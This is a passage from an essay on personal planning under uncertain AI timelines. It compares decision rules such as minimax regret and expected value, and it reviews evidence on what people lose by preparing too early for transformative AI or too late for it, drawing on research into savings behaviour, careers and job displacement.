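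*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's axioms to characterize a version of minimax regret for someone who will receive data before acting. Under the new axioms, how two plans compare can depend on the rest of the menu only when their results depend on things that stay unknown, and not just on what the person will observe.

Manski defends the rule on practical grounds. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), he points out that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must satisfy the condition. He agrees with the economist Amartya Sen that a violation means little until one knows the setting, and asks instead whether violating the condition makes anyone worse off. When minimax regret selects a single plan, no other available plan can do at least as well in every future and better in at least one, so he sees no sound reason to reject the rule.

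His point holds in the example if the four plans are the only options, but it fails for the choice in the table if the person can mix them. An even blend of the middle and reckless plans would score 92.5 and 45 in the two futures, better in both than the 70 and 40 for betting everything. Across all possible blends, minimax regret selects about 65% middle and 35% reckless, with a largest regret of 42. A person can divide savings this way, but probably not a choice such as whether to enrol in a medical degree.

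The problem also arises only with certain additions. Under one of Stoye's axioms, as Anderson and Zachary describe it, adding a plan that doesn't beat the best existing plan in any future can't change the choice unless the new plan is itself chosen. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret can't produce the "decoy effect", in which shoppers favour a product because the shop has placed a slightly worse version beside it. A planner therefore needs to check only the plans that score highest in at least one future. If they would refuse one of those in any case, they should remove it and recalculate before trusting the result.

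### Decisions that can be divided

Minimax regret is particularly attractive for decisions about money because it usually leads a person to split the money between options. Suppose the 38-year-old has $10,000 to save. In the savings account, it will be worth $10,000 to them whenever AI comes, but in the locked pension it would be worth $15,000 if AI comes late and $4,000 if it comes early.

Putting everything in the pension risks a regret of $6,000 in the early future, and putting everything in savings risks a regret of $5,000 in the late future. Each dollar moved from the pension to savings reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the best split makes them equal. Manski's formula for the share that goes to option B is (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)], where U and L are the highest and lowest values of each option. With the pension as A and savings as B, the share is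 6,000 / 11,000, so about $5,450 goes into savings and the largest regret falls to about $2,730.

Under maximin, the whole $10,000 goes into savings. Someone who maximizes expected dollars would also put it all in one place, choosing the pension if the chance of early AI is below 45% and savings if it is above. A person would split the money only if each extra dollar mattered less to them the more they had, as is true for most people.

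### Using rough probabilities

Most people who say they have no idea when AI will arrive would still refuse to bet at even odds that it will come next Tuesday. They have some probabilities in mind, however vague, and a rule that ignores them treats a future with a 2% chance the same as one with a 60% chance. Such a rule still requires judgment, because somebody has to decide which futures to consider, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Anderson and Zachary warn that, because the result often depends on very few scenarios, planners may only be replacing arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

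Manski replies that theorists have struggled for decades to say where such probabilities should come from. They have proposed several standard starting points but haven't agreed on one, and the choice affects the decision. He also warns against "incredible certitude", his term for reporting exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions.

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory, because people seldom need an exact probability. The person who put 20% on the two early futures together is well below the threshold of 1/3. Their averages are 88 for ignoring AI, 84 for the middle plan and 46 for betting everything, and the top two would switch places only if the 20% were too low by more than 13 percentage points. Someone who took the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% as their chance of "early", ignoring any delay before pay falls, would be in the range where the middle plan has the highest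 average, though 35% is only just above the threshold.

People torn between two forecasters can use both forecasts by applying a rule Savage suggested for groups, such as juries, whose members want the same thing but disagree about probabilities. They treat the two forecasters as the group. For each forecast, they calculate how much expected value each plan would lose compared with the best plan under that forecast, and then they choose the plan whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose one forecaster gives early AI an 80% chance and the other gives it 10%, and the reckless plan is still available.

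| Plan | Loss if the chance is 80% | Loss if the chance is 10% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore AI | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Bet everything on early | 36 | 51 | 51 |
| Middle | 34 | 7 | 34 |
| Reckless | 0 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

The middle plan ranks first again because neither forecaster is certain, so the reckless plan's 125 no longer counts in full. But if the first forecaster said 95% instead of 80%, betting everything would again rank first, by 51 to 57. Savage admitted that his rule was "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion has the same influence whether one person holds it or a thousand do. The planner still has to decide whose forecasts are reasonable enough to include.

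Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, offer a less drastic option than fully including or excluding a forecaster. They give each set of probabilities a weight and multiply the losses by it. If the person trusts the 95% forecaster half as much as the other, the middle plan's larger weighted loss is about 29, well below the other plans'.

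### Impact on the world and one's own welfare

A first-year university student used expected value on LessWrong to decide between two ways of working on AI safety. One was a sprint into technical research. The other was a slower investment in finishing a degree, building foundations and perhaps helping the field grow. The student guessed how much good each would do:

| Path | Short timeline | Medium timeline |
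|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 |

At even odds, the sprint averages 3.5 units of impact and the slow investment averages 25. If p is the chance of a short timeline, the two plans are equal when 5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), or p = 48/53, which is about 91%. The sprint is the better bet only if the student is more than about 91% sure of early arrival. The student thought that so much confidence about something this uncertain should itself be a worry.

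The numbers are made up, as the student says, and the threshold depends on them. If the slow investment were worth 20 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 78%. If instead the sprint were worth 20 in a short timeline, perhaps because the field was desperate for people, it would fall to 71%. The better plan also depends on the rule. Maximin favors the sprint, because its worst case is 2 and the slow investment's is 0. Minimax regret favors the slow investment, because its largest regret is 5 and the sprint's is 48.

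Expected value suits this question because the student is trying to improve the world, and the good that different people do adds up. If timelines are short and investing slowly proves useless, the student will have contributed nothing, but others who chose to sprint may have contributed a good deal. A funder supporting a hundred such students would care about the total, which would hardly change if one student contributed nothing. The fiftieth unit of impact may also be worth nearly as much as the first, just as curing the fiftieth patient matters as much to the world as curing the first.

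A person's own income is different, because each extra dollar matters less the more they already have. Suppose each of the student's units were $10,000 of yearly income for life, with $2,000 in place of zero because nobody can live on nothing. The sprint would then pay $50,000 in a short timeline and $20,000 in a medium one, and the slow investment would pay $2,000 in a short timeline and $500,000 in a medium one. Measured in dollars, the threshold is still 91%. But going from $2,000 to $50,000 is the difference between hunger and an ordinary life, while going from $20,000 to $500,000 mostly buys things the person could have done without.

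Economists often represent this by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. In this example, income is 25 times higher with the sprint than with the slow investment if the timeline is short, and 25 times lower if it is medium, so the threshold drops from 91% to exactly 50%. If the worst outcome were $1,000 a year instead of $2,000, the threshold would drop to 45%.

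The rule is still expected value, applied to welfare instead of money. The more weight a person gives to bad outcomes, the closer their choices come to maximin. Anderson and Zachary show that in the extreme case, the choice depends only on the worst possible future, however unlikely it is. Few people are that cautious, since most accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. But advice from someone who is maximizing impact can be badly wrong for a person who has to live on the result, so anyone weighing both should score each plan separately for impact and for their own welfare. The student could find that the slow path is best for the world but that they can't afford it without six months of rent in the bank.

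### Regret as a feeling

In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory of choice based on regret. In its simplest form, the value of getting x when the other choice would have given y is u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the ordinary value of an outcome and R is negative when the other choice would have been better. People weight these values by probability, so regret they foresee can change what they choose. The theory aims to explain how people behave, and it implies that they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Anderson and Zachary note that researchers still dispute how well the evidence supports it.

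What people expect to learn afterwards affects how much regret they anticipate. Someone who takes a sure $40 instead of a coin toss for $100 may never find out how the coin would have landed, but everyone will find out what happened with AI. Both the person who cashed in a pension and their neighbours will know by 2045 whether it was a mistake.

People are poor judges of how bad regret will feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2004 that commuters expected to feel more regret after missing a train by one minute than by five. Commuters who had actually missed a train felt about the same regret in both cases, and less than the others had predicted, partly because they blamed something other than themselves. A person who keeps saving only because they dread looking foolish may be giving too much weight to a feeling that would pass.

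The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s that people tend to be more troubled by what they did soon after a decision, but when they look back over their lives, they more often regret things they failed to do, such as finishing their education or spending more time with their family. This is a reason to take seriously the things a cautious plan would put off, such as a trip or having a child. But it is weak evidence about how to prepare for AI, because the people in these studies were looking back on ordinary lives in which pensions and wages continued, and most had not gambled their savings and lost.

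If felt regret would make someone's life worse, it belongs in the scores. A person who knows they would be miserable for years after an unnecessary sacrifice could take five points off that outcome and then apply whichever rule they prefer.

### Matching the rule to the choice

For one's own welfare, a worst-case test works best as a floor. The planner first rules out any plan that could leave them unable to pay for food, housing or medical care in a future where another plan would have prevented it. That last condition is needed because no amount of saving can protect against extinction. If a score of 0 means destitution at 70, this step removes the reckless plan, which then no longer distorts the regrets of the others. The planner should set the floor low and before looking at the results, because a floor of 50 would leave only the middle plan and so decide the choice by itself.

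Expected value is the natural rule for small or often repeated choices, such as whether to buy a year's AI subscription, and for donations and other work meant to benefit the world. It also suits a large personal choice if the scores measure welfare instead of dollars and every probability the person finds believable falls on the same side of the threshold.

Minimax regret is most useful for a large, one-time choice when the plausible probabilities favor different plans. In the original table, expected value can't pick a plan for someone who is unsure whether the chance of early AI is 20% or 50%. Compared with ignoring AI, the middle plan scores 4 points lower if 20% is right and 5 points higher if 50% is right. They can choose the middle plan without deciding which probability is right, as long as it still has the lowest maximum regret after they remove any plan they would never follow.

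Robust decision-making suits a person who doesn't like any of the plans on the list and has time to design a better one. They can take their favourite, find the future in which it fails worst, and change the part that causes the failure. If the middle plan scores only 60 in the early future mostly because its mortgage needs two salaries, a smaller house might raise that score to 70 and lower the late score from 90 to 88. The revised plan would have the highest expected value whenever the chance of early AI was above about 29%.

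## What it costs to prepare for early AI that comes late

To use any of these rules, a planner has to score how a plan made for early AI turns out if AI comes late. The financial cost is easy to calculate after assuming a rate of return. It's harder to score the loss from leaving a profession or not having a child, and a planner who counts only money will underestimate the total loss.

### Ten years without saving

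Suppose a 30-year-old stops putting $6,000 a year into a pension because they expect AI to make savings pointless. By 40 little has changed, so they start again. Assume the fund would have earned 5% a year after inflation, with contributions made at the end of each year, and ignore tax.

By age 40, the ten contributions would have grown to 6,000 × (1.05¹⁰ − 1) / 0.05, or about $75,500. Over the next 25 years, that sum would have grown by a factor of 1.05²⁵, or 3.39, to about $256,000 in today's money. Contributions make up only $60,000 of this. The first missed payment accounts for $31,500 of the loss at 65 and the last for $20,300.

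If an employer would have added 50 cents for every dollar, each missed payment was worth $9,000 and the total loss is about $383,000. The loss also depends heavily on the rate of return. Without the match, it is $144,000 at 3% and $450,000 at 7%.

The person did have an extra $60,000 to spend in their thirties, and they may have enjoyed it. Without an employer match, they only moved spending from old age to youth, which is a mistake if they needed the money more at 65. Losing a match is worse, because they got nothing in exchange for the $30,000 their employer would have paid in, which would have been worth about $128,000 by 65.

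### Leaving a degree unfinished

Among full-time American workers aged 25 and over, those with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $1,543 a week in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those with some college but no degree earned a median of $1,020, or about $27,000 less a year.

A student who leaves might not have gained all of that by staying, since people who finish also tend to differ in health, family money and aptitude. Suppose the degree itself accounts for half the gap, or $13,600 a year. For someone one year from graduating, forty years of that extra pay is worth about $222,000 today, discounted at 5%. Leaving saves a year's tuition, say $15,000, and lets the student earn up to $53,000 in that year, so the net cost of leaving is around $150,000 before tax. The case for staying is much less clear for a first-year student, who has most of the tuition and unpaid study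 ahead, and it also depends on the length of the course.

### What people say they have given up

People's own accounts show other downsides. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from around 2022, a programmer who had taken "enormous quality of life hits" to retire early now spends more. A recently qualified doctor in India had ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years, and thought writing a novel would now be a waste of time. These anecdotes come from people who chose to answer a question online, so they can't show how common such choices are.

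Another commenter had decided that looking after their long-term health was not worth the effort, and had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car crash, though they noticed that eating too much unhealthy food made them feel worse straight away. They still planned to save enough to retire early, because they would be anxious without a nest egg. If AI comes late, they will have protected their savings but not their health, which is harder to restore. A person can still add to a small pension at 50, but can't undo twenty years of high blood pressure.

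Some of the changes would have been good whenever AI arrived. One commenter asked out their crushes, and another got back together with a partner of about ten years. A sense that time is short can push people to do things they had put off for no good reason.

The doctor still intended to marry and have children, despite thinking that the children might not live past childhood. Someone who instead puts off having a child from age 33 to 43, waiting for AI that doesn't arrive, may no longer be able to have one.

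### People who expected the end

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, predicted that God would carry the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy everything else five months later. News reports described followers emptying their bank accounts and closing their businesses. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some followers money in the two weeks before 21 May to test whether they really believed the prophecy (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

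Each participant compared $5 at once with fifty amounts, from $1 to $500, payable in four weeks, after the world was due to end. They circled every amount they would rather have than the $5. For some participants, chosen by coin toss, the researchers then drew one of the amounts at random. If the participant had circled it, they got that amount in four weeks, and if not, they got $5 at once, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. For comparison, the researchers made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church, whose members also expect Judgment Day but don't claim to know when.

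The 29 Adventists typically wanted at least $7 later to give up $5 now. Of the 23 Camping followers, all but one turned down every later amount below $500. A person is indifferent between $5 now and a later payment v when 5 = δpv, where δ is the discount for ordinary impatience and p is the probability they assign to money still being useful. With p = 1, the Adventists' $7 gives δ = 5/7. Using the same δ and v = $500 for the followers gives p = 1.4%, so they were at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Raising the chance that the choice would count from 6% to 50% made no detectable difference, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

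Hardly anyone is that sure about AI. On the same test, someone who gave a 50% chance that money would be useless by the payment date should ask for $14 instead of $7, and someone who gave 65% should ask for $20. Those are still large premiums, since money earning 5% a year takes about 14 years to double. But whatever odds they state, a person who refuses to save on any terms is behaving like Camping's followers.

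After the date passed, the followers kept proposing new ones on their online forum. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator suggested midnight in Jerusalem, and when that failed too, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. AI forecasters have also moved their dates, but in both directions as evidence came in. Someone who only ever pushes their date back, by a year or two each time, can go a decade without saving even though they never decided to. Augenblick and colleagues could not contact their participants again, so the experiment measures how sincere the participants were but not how much they lost.

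Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because the danger was real and nobody knew how large it was. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving. The link remained after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

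*Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) offers the explanation that a greater threat shortens the future people expect to have, so they are less willing to put off spending. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), an earlier study of national saving rates, found a large effect but did not treat it as conclusive. Many other things changed in the American economy along with the threat of war, and in the surveys, some unmeasured trait could make people both fearful and bad at saving. Still, a 30-year-old who saved less in 1983 because they feared a nuclear war turned 65 in 2018 with less money for retirement, and the war had not happened.

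Smaller fears may also affect saving. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle surveyed about 4,500 people for *YOLO* (2019) and found that the young underestimate their chances of survival. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8%, so he thinks he is twelve times as likely to die as he really is. Young people gave a lot of weight to rare, vivid dangers such as plane crashes and animal attacks.

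The researchers put these beliefs into a standard model of saving, in which a person compares the pleasure of spending now with the value of the future multiplied by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The average person in the model reached retirement with 26% less saved than someone who used official mortality tables. In the survey, pessimists were more likely to save nothing, and this link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. The researchers are cautious about saying that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

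Extinction from AI would play the same role in that model as a plane crash, and people often give it a probability much larger than seven percentage points, so fear of AI could plausibly have a big effect on saving. But an actuary can show the young man in the example how far off his estimate is, while nobody can do that for someone who puts 30% on an AI catastrophe by 2035. All three lines of research also concern futures in which savings become useless. None covers "Early without support", where the people who had stopped saving would suffer most.

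### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, a deadline that has now passed.

The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% since then, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and a recruiting firm counted 7,469 open posts in May 2026. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites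 official projections that radiologist employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The growth in pay is smaller after inflation. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average radiologist pay at $520,000 in 2025, about 48% more than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over the same decade.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. By 2017 the model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later systems beat doctors on tests covering hundreds of diseases. But a tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when another hospital uses it. American public insurance pays only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and malpractice insurers have been reluctant to cover software working alone. Todd pointed out that radiologists also do much besides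 reading scans. Doctors have ordered more scans as imaging became faster, and radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis.

How much a student lost by taking the advice depends on what they did instead. Training lasts five or six years, so someone who began in 2016 would have finished by 2022 and could already have had four well-paid years. A student who became a cardiologist instead may have lost little, but one who gave up medicine probably lost a great deal.

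Surveys suggest that fear of AI put students off radiology. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020), nearly half of 484 British medical students said AI made them less likely to consider the field. In a smaller São Paulo survey, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, 11 of the 26 students who had ever considered radiology had dropped the idea because of AI. But these were stated intentions, and actual American applications rose by about 39% between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 rounds, according to *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears*.

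A profession can also stay safe for its members while becoming harder to join. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warns that AI may be taking over the routine work beginners used to learn from. The article gives no figures for this, and its main example is a shortage of about 600 scanner operators, called technologists, in the San Francisco Bay Area. It does suggest that a student choosing a career should look at hiring of new graduates as well as total employment.

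### Mowshowitz's case for a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thinks advanced AI would very likely kill everyone if someone built it reasonably soon. He still advises people who share his fears to keep saving, have children if they want them, and avoid debt other than a mortgage. His 2023 post *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* is based on the claim that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who puts a high probability on disaster.

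His first reason is that a normal future could still happen. AI might run out of training data, or regulation might keep it out of much of the economy. His second is that there are few good ways to trade a normal future for a better present. He writes that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but over years it feels empty and the future fills you with dread. People who have sacrificed a lot for a belief also find it harder to admit they were wrong.

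Borrowing is a risky way to prepare for early AI. Suppose someone takes out a loan due in 2033, expecting the world to end first. If they mean to repay it should the world survive, they have to start setting money aside now, so the loan gains them little. If they don't set money aside, they will be in serious trouble in 2033 unless they were right about both the date and the outcome. By contrast, an American who saves in a retirement account and then needs the money early can usually get it within about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax. Mowshowitz points out that after enough years the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty.

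Some of his argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. He argued then that even on the shortest timelines he had seen, with doom likely within the decade, people would have time to suffer from bad debts and burnout. Someone who now expects AI to transform everything by 2028 could live on credit until then. His view that people soon tire of constant fun is based on his own sense of how people work, and he allows that "each of us is different".

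His case is strongest against giving up on the future altogether. It is much weaker against someone who cuts their pension contributions by a third to travel while their parents are still well. He would probably approve of that choice, since he suggests doing the most important things on a bucket list early.

### Whether past false alarms count

A person who expects AI soon can reply that their alarm is unlike these. Camping worked from Bible verses, which don't change, whereas AI systems improve measurably each year, and METR's estimate suggests that AI research itself has sped up. The reasons radiologists kept their jobs could also stop applying. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who described the growth in their numbers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run "as long as AI doesn't make this quantum leap" to general intelligence. Works in Progress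 also accepts that a sharp rise in capabilities could change radiologists' prospects.

Another problem with counting failed doomsdays is that nobody would be here to count a prediction of human extinction that had come true. Mowshowitz repeats a story that the RAND employees who planned for nuclear war did not pay into their retirement accounts. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. They lost money, but that doesn't show they misjudged the odds of war.

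The reply is good when the question is how likely early AI is. Someone with strong evidence for early arrival shouldn't discard it because a radio preacher got a date wrong. Predictions about jobs deserve a little more weight, because people survive to record the successes as well as the failures. That record includes radiologists and bank tellers.

But the reply doesn't change the cost of being wrong. The saver who stopped at 30 has $256,000 less at 65, whether they took their date from scripture or from the best forecasting model. Better evidence makes that outcome less likely, so a planner should lower the probability of late AI without changing how the plan scores if AI does come late.

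### Which losses can be made good

A score for late AI should also depend on whether the person can recover once they see that AI is late. People can partly recover from most of the losses above.

| Cost | What can be recovered | What usually stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of skipped saving | The $256,000, with about $5,400 a year of extra saving from 40 to 65 | The employer's match |
| Unfinished degree | The qualification, if the college will take them back | Higher pay in the years between |
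| Debt | A clean record, after years of repayments | The interest |
| Neglected health | Much of one's fitness | Damage from smoking or a cancer found late |
| Abandoned profession | A job in the field, often at a lower level | Seniority, and sometimes the licence |
| Children not had | Parenthood for some, through fertility treatment or adoption | For many, the chance itself |

Catching up costs more the longer a person waits. If the saver in the first example waits until 50 to start, they need about $11,800 a year instead of $5,400. Few people whose pay has stopped rising can set aside that much, so for most of them the loss is permanent.

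Acting on an early date for a short time is therefore much cheaper than acting on it for a decade. If the 30-year-old had skipped only two years of saving, they would be about $61,500 short at 65 and could close the gap by saving roughly $770 more a year from the age of 32. Someone convinced that AI will arrive by 2028 can make up the missed pension saving if they are wrong, but a 41-year-old who waits the same two years before trying for a child may lose the chance to have one.

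## What it costs to be unprepared when AI comes early

People who prepare for early AI usually have years to catch up if it comes late, but people who lose their jobs before they have prepared may have only as long as their savings last. Nobody has lived through an early arrival of transformative AI, so the best evidence on the losses it could cause comes from ordinary mass layoffs, which economists have studied for decades.

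### What happens to pay after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, matched 13 years of quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania with information about each worker's employer. They followed people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986. Their main results cover firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. A firm that sheds so many people can't be cutting only its weakest workers, so the layoff probably explains most of what happened to these people afterwards.

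The three economists estimated what each person would have earned by staying, using that person's own history and the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs. Six years after the layoff, actual pay was still $1,500 a quarter below the estimate, or 25% of the person's old earnings. The gap had barely narrowed since the third year. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years. The sample leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so it misses some of those who did worst.

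*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records for men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. It found that earnings losses were much larger for men who lost their jobs in a recession.

| | Job lost in an expansion | Job lost in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the first year | 25% of old pay | 39% of old pay |
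| Loss 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15 to 20% |
| Total over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year | 1.6 years of old pay | 2.5 years of old pay |

The total also varied with the national unemployment rate. It was 1.4 years of previous pay when the rate was below 6% and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 and $168,000.

Men who lost a job in their twenties during a recession earned 22% less over the next 20 years than they otherwise would have. Those who lost a job in their forties also earned 22% less, over 15 years, and those in their fifties earned 31% less over ten.

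Economists disagree about why losing a job reduces earnings so much more in a recession. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) used German records and found that displaced workers' moves to lower-paying firms were key to explaining both why their wages stayed lower and why the fall nearly doubled in downturns. But in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied Washington State after the 2008 crash and could trace only 17% of the losses to losing the old employer's pay premium. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* proposes that employers raise hiring standards for skilled occupations in a recession, so some people have to start again in another line of work. Under any of these explanations, a person does worse by looking for work when many others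 are looking too.

### When technology is the cause

Goldman Sachs economists tracked more than 20,000 Americans in two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade. In the ten years after workers lost jobs in those occupations, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of workers who lost jobs in other occupations, according to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

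Many workers who lost their jobs to technology ended up in more routine work, because the same technology had reduced the value of their skills. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest. People who took vocational or technical training within three years were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again, though those who enrol may be more determined or better able to make the time.

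Goldman has since produced its first results for people who lost AI-exposed jobs from 2025 onwards (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). These workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five extra weeks to return to full-time work, and younger people took about three. The pattern resembles that of earlier waves of technology, but the data cover too short a period to show whether pay will recover.

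### What has and hasn't appeared in the data

Losing a job to AI is still rare. Goldman's December tracker counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, out of roughly 1.6 million layoffs a month nationwide. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In June, Goldman estimated from its modelling that affected industries were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month.

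The same tracker estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs support the economy but would be little help to a 50-year-old bookkeeper, and they end when the buildings are finished.

No wave of layoffs came in 2026. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But hiring has been weak. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

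The clearest change is in the employment of people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

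Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, against 6% for the whole sample. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and base pay was hardly affected. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

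Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists pointed to interest rates, while others blamed overhiring by technology firms, remote work or the pandemic. Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management sees the trouble as part of a job market in which firms do little hiring or firing. That would explain why young people in general struggle to find work, but not why exposed jobs differ from less exposed ones, unless firms have cut office hiring more than other hiring.

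Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and adjusted for remote work and exposure to interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. They don't claim to have measured AI's effect. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody knows how large a part.

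ADP's July figures continue the trend. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment grew 0.1% over the year in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed, while employment of 22-to-25-year-olds shrank by 1.3%. If AI comes early, a new graduate may therefore never get a first job, a harm that studies of laid-off workers don't measure.

Goldman expects AI to displace more people after 2027, and thinks the timing will depend on the next recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions, but fell in each of several recessions since the early 1980s and didn't recover. In 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for every percentage-point rise in national unemployment. If this pattern holds for AI, many people will lose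 their jobs when doing so does the most harm, and steady employment figures during an expansion will be a poor guide to the risk.

Sceptics interpret the same calm differently. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow as AI takes over other tasks. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. These are reasons to put more weight on the "Gradual" and "Late" futures, though they would be less reassuring to someone whose employer had run short of money.

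### Why past layoffs may be a poor guide

Goldman forecasts that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 125,000 a month, which would add about 8% to current layoffs. If AI came early and workers had no support, the shock would be far larger, and past losses probably understate how much people would lose.

Most displaced workers in the past could apply to another firm for similar work. In Pennsylvania, displaced workers who left manufacturing ended up earning 38% less than expected, while those who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20% less. Some who left may have had weaker prospects anyway, but if a whole occupation shrinks at once, far more people will have to leave it.

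The older studies also measure a displaced worker's loss against the pay of people who kept their jobs, which works only if those people's pay is unaffected. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with those who had stayed at the same troubled firm, the estimated loss fell from $1,500 to $1,200 a quarter, because the stayers' pay had suffered too. If AI pushed down pay across the economy, such a comparison would miss most of the loss.

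The loss could also be smaller. Pennsylvania had a deep recession in the early 1980s, and its long-serving workers had more to lose than someone two years into a job. AI might make goods cheaper, so that a lower wage buys more.

Public support could help a great deal, but existing programmes do not cover most of the loss. Davis and von Wachter note that even Germany's generous unemployment insurance replaces only a modest share of displaced workers' lost earnings. Governments can do more when the need is sudden and obvious. In spring 2020, the United States added $600 a week to unemployment benefits soon after the pandemic closed workplaces. If AI displaces workers in one occupation after another, there might never be such a clear emergency.

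Money doesn't undo all the harm of losing a job, either. Even in Sweden and Norway, displaced workers had higher death rates in the years that followed. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, fears that people who built their identity around work will suffer even if they have enough to live on. He cites a Swedish study that found more symptoms of depression among retirees who had drawn their self-esteem from success in their jobs. Retirement is only a rough comparison, since most retirees knew approximately when they would stop working.

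### How fixed debts turn a pay cut into insolvency

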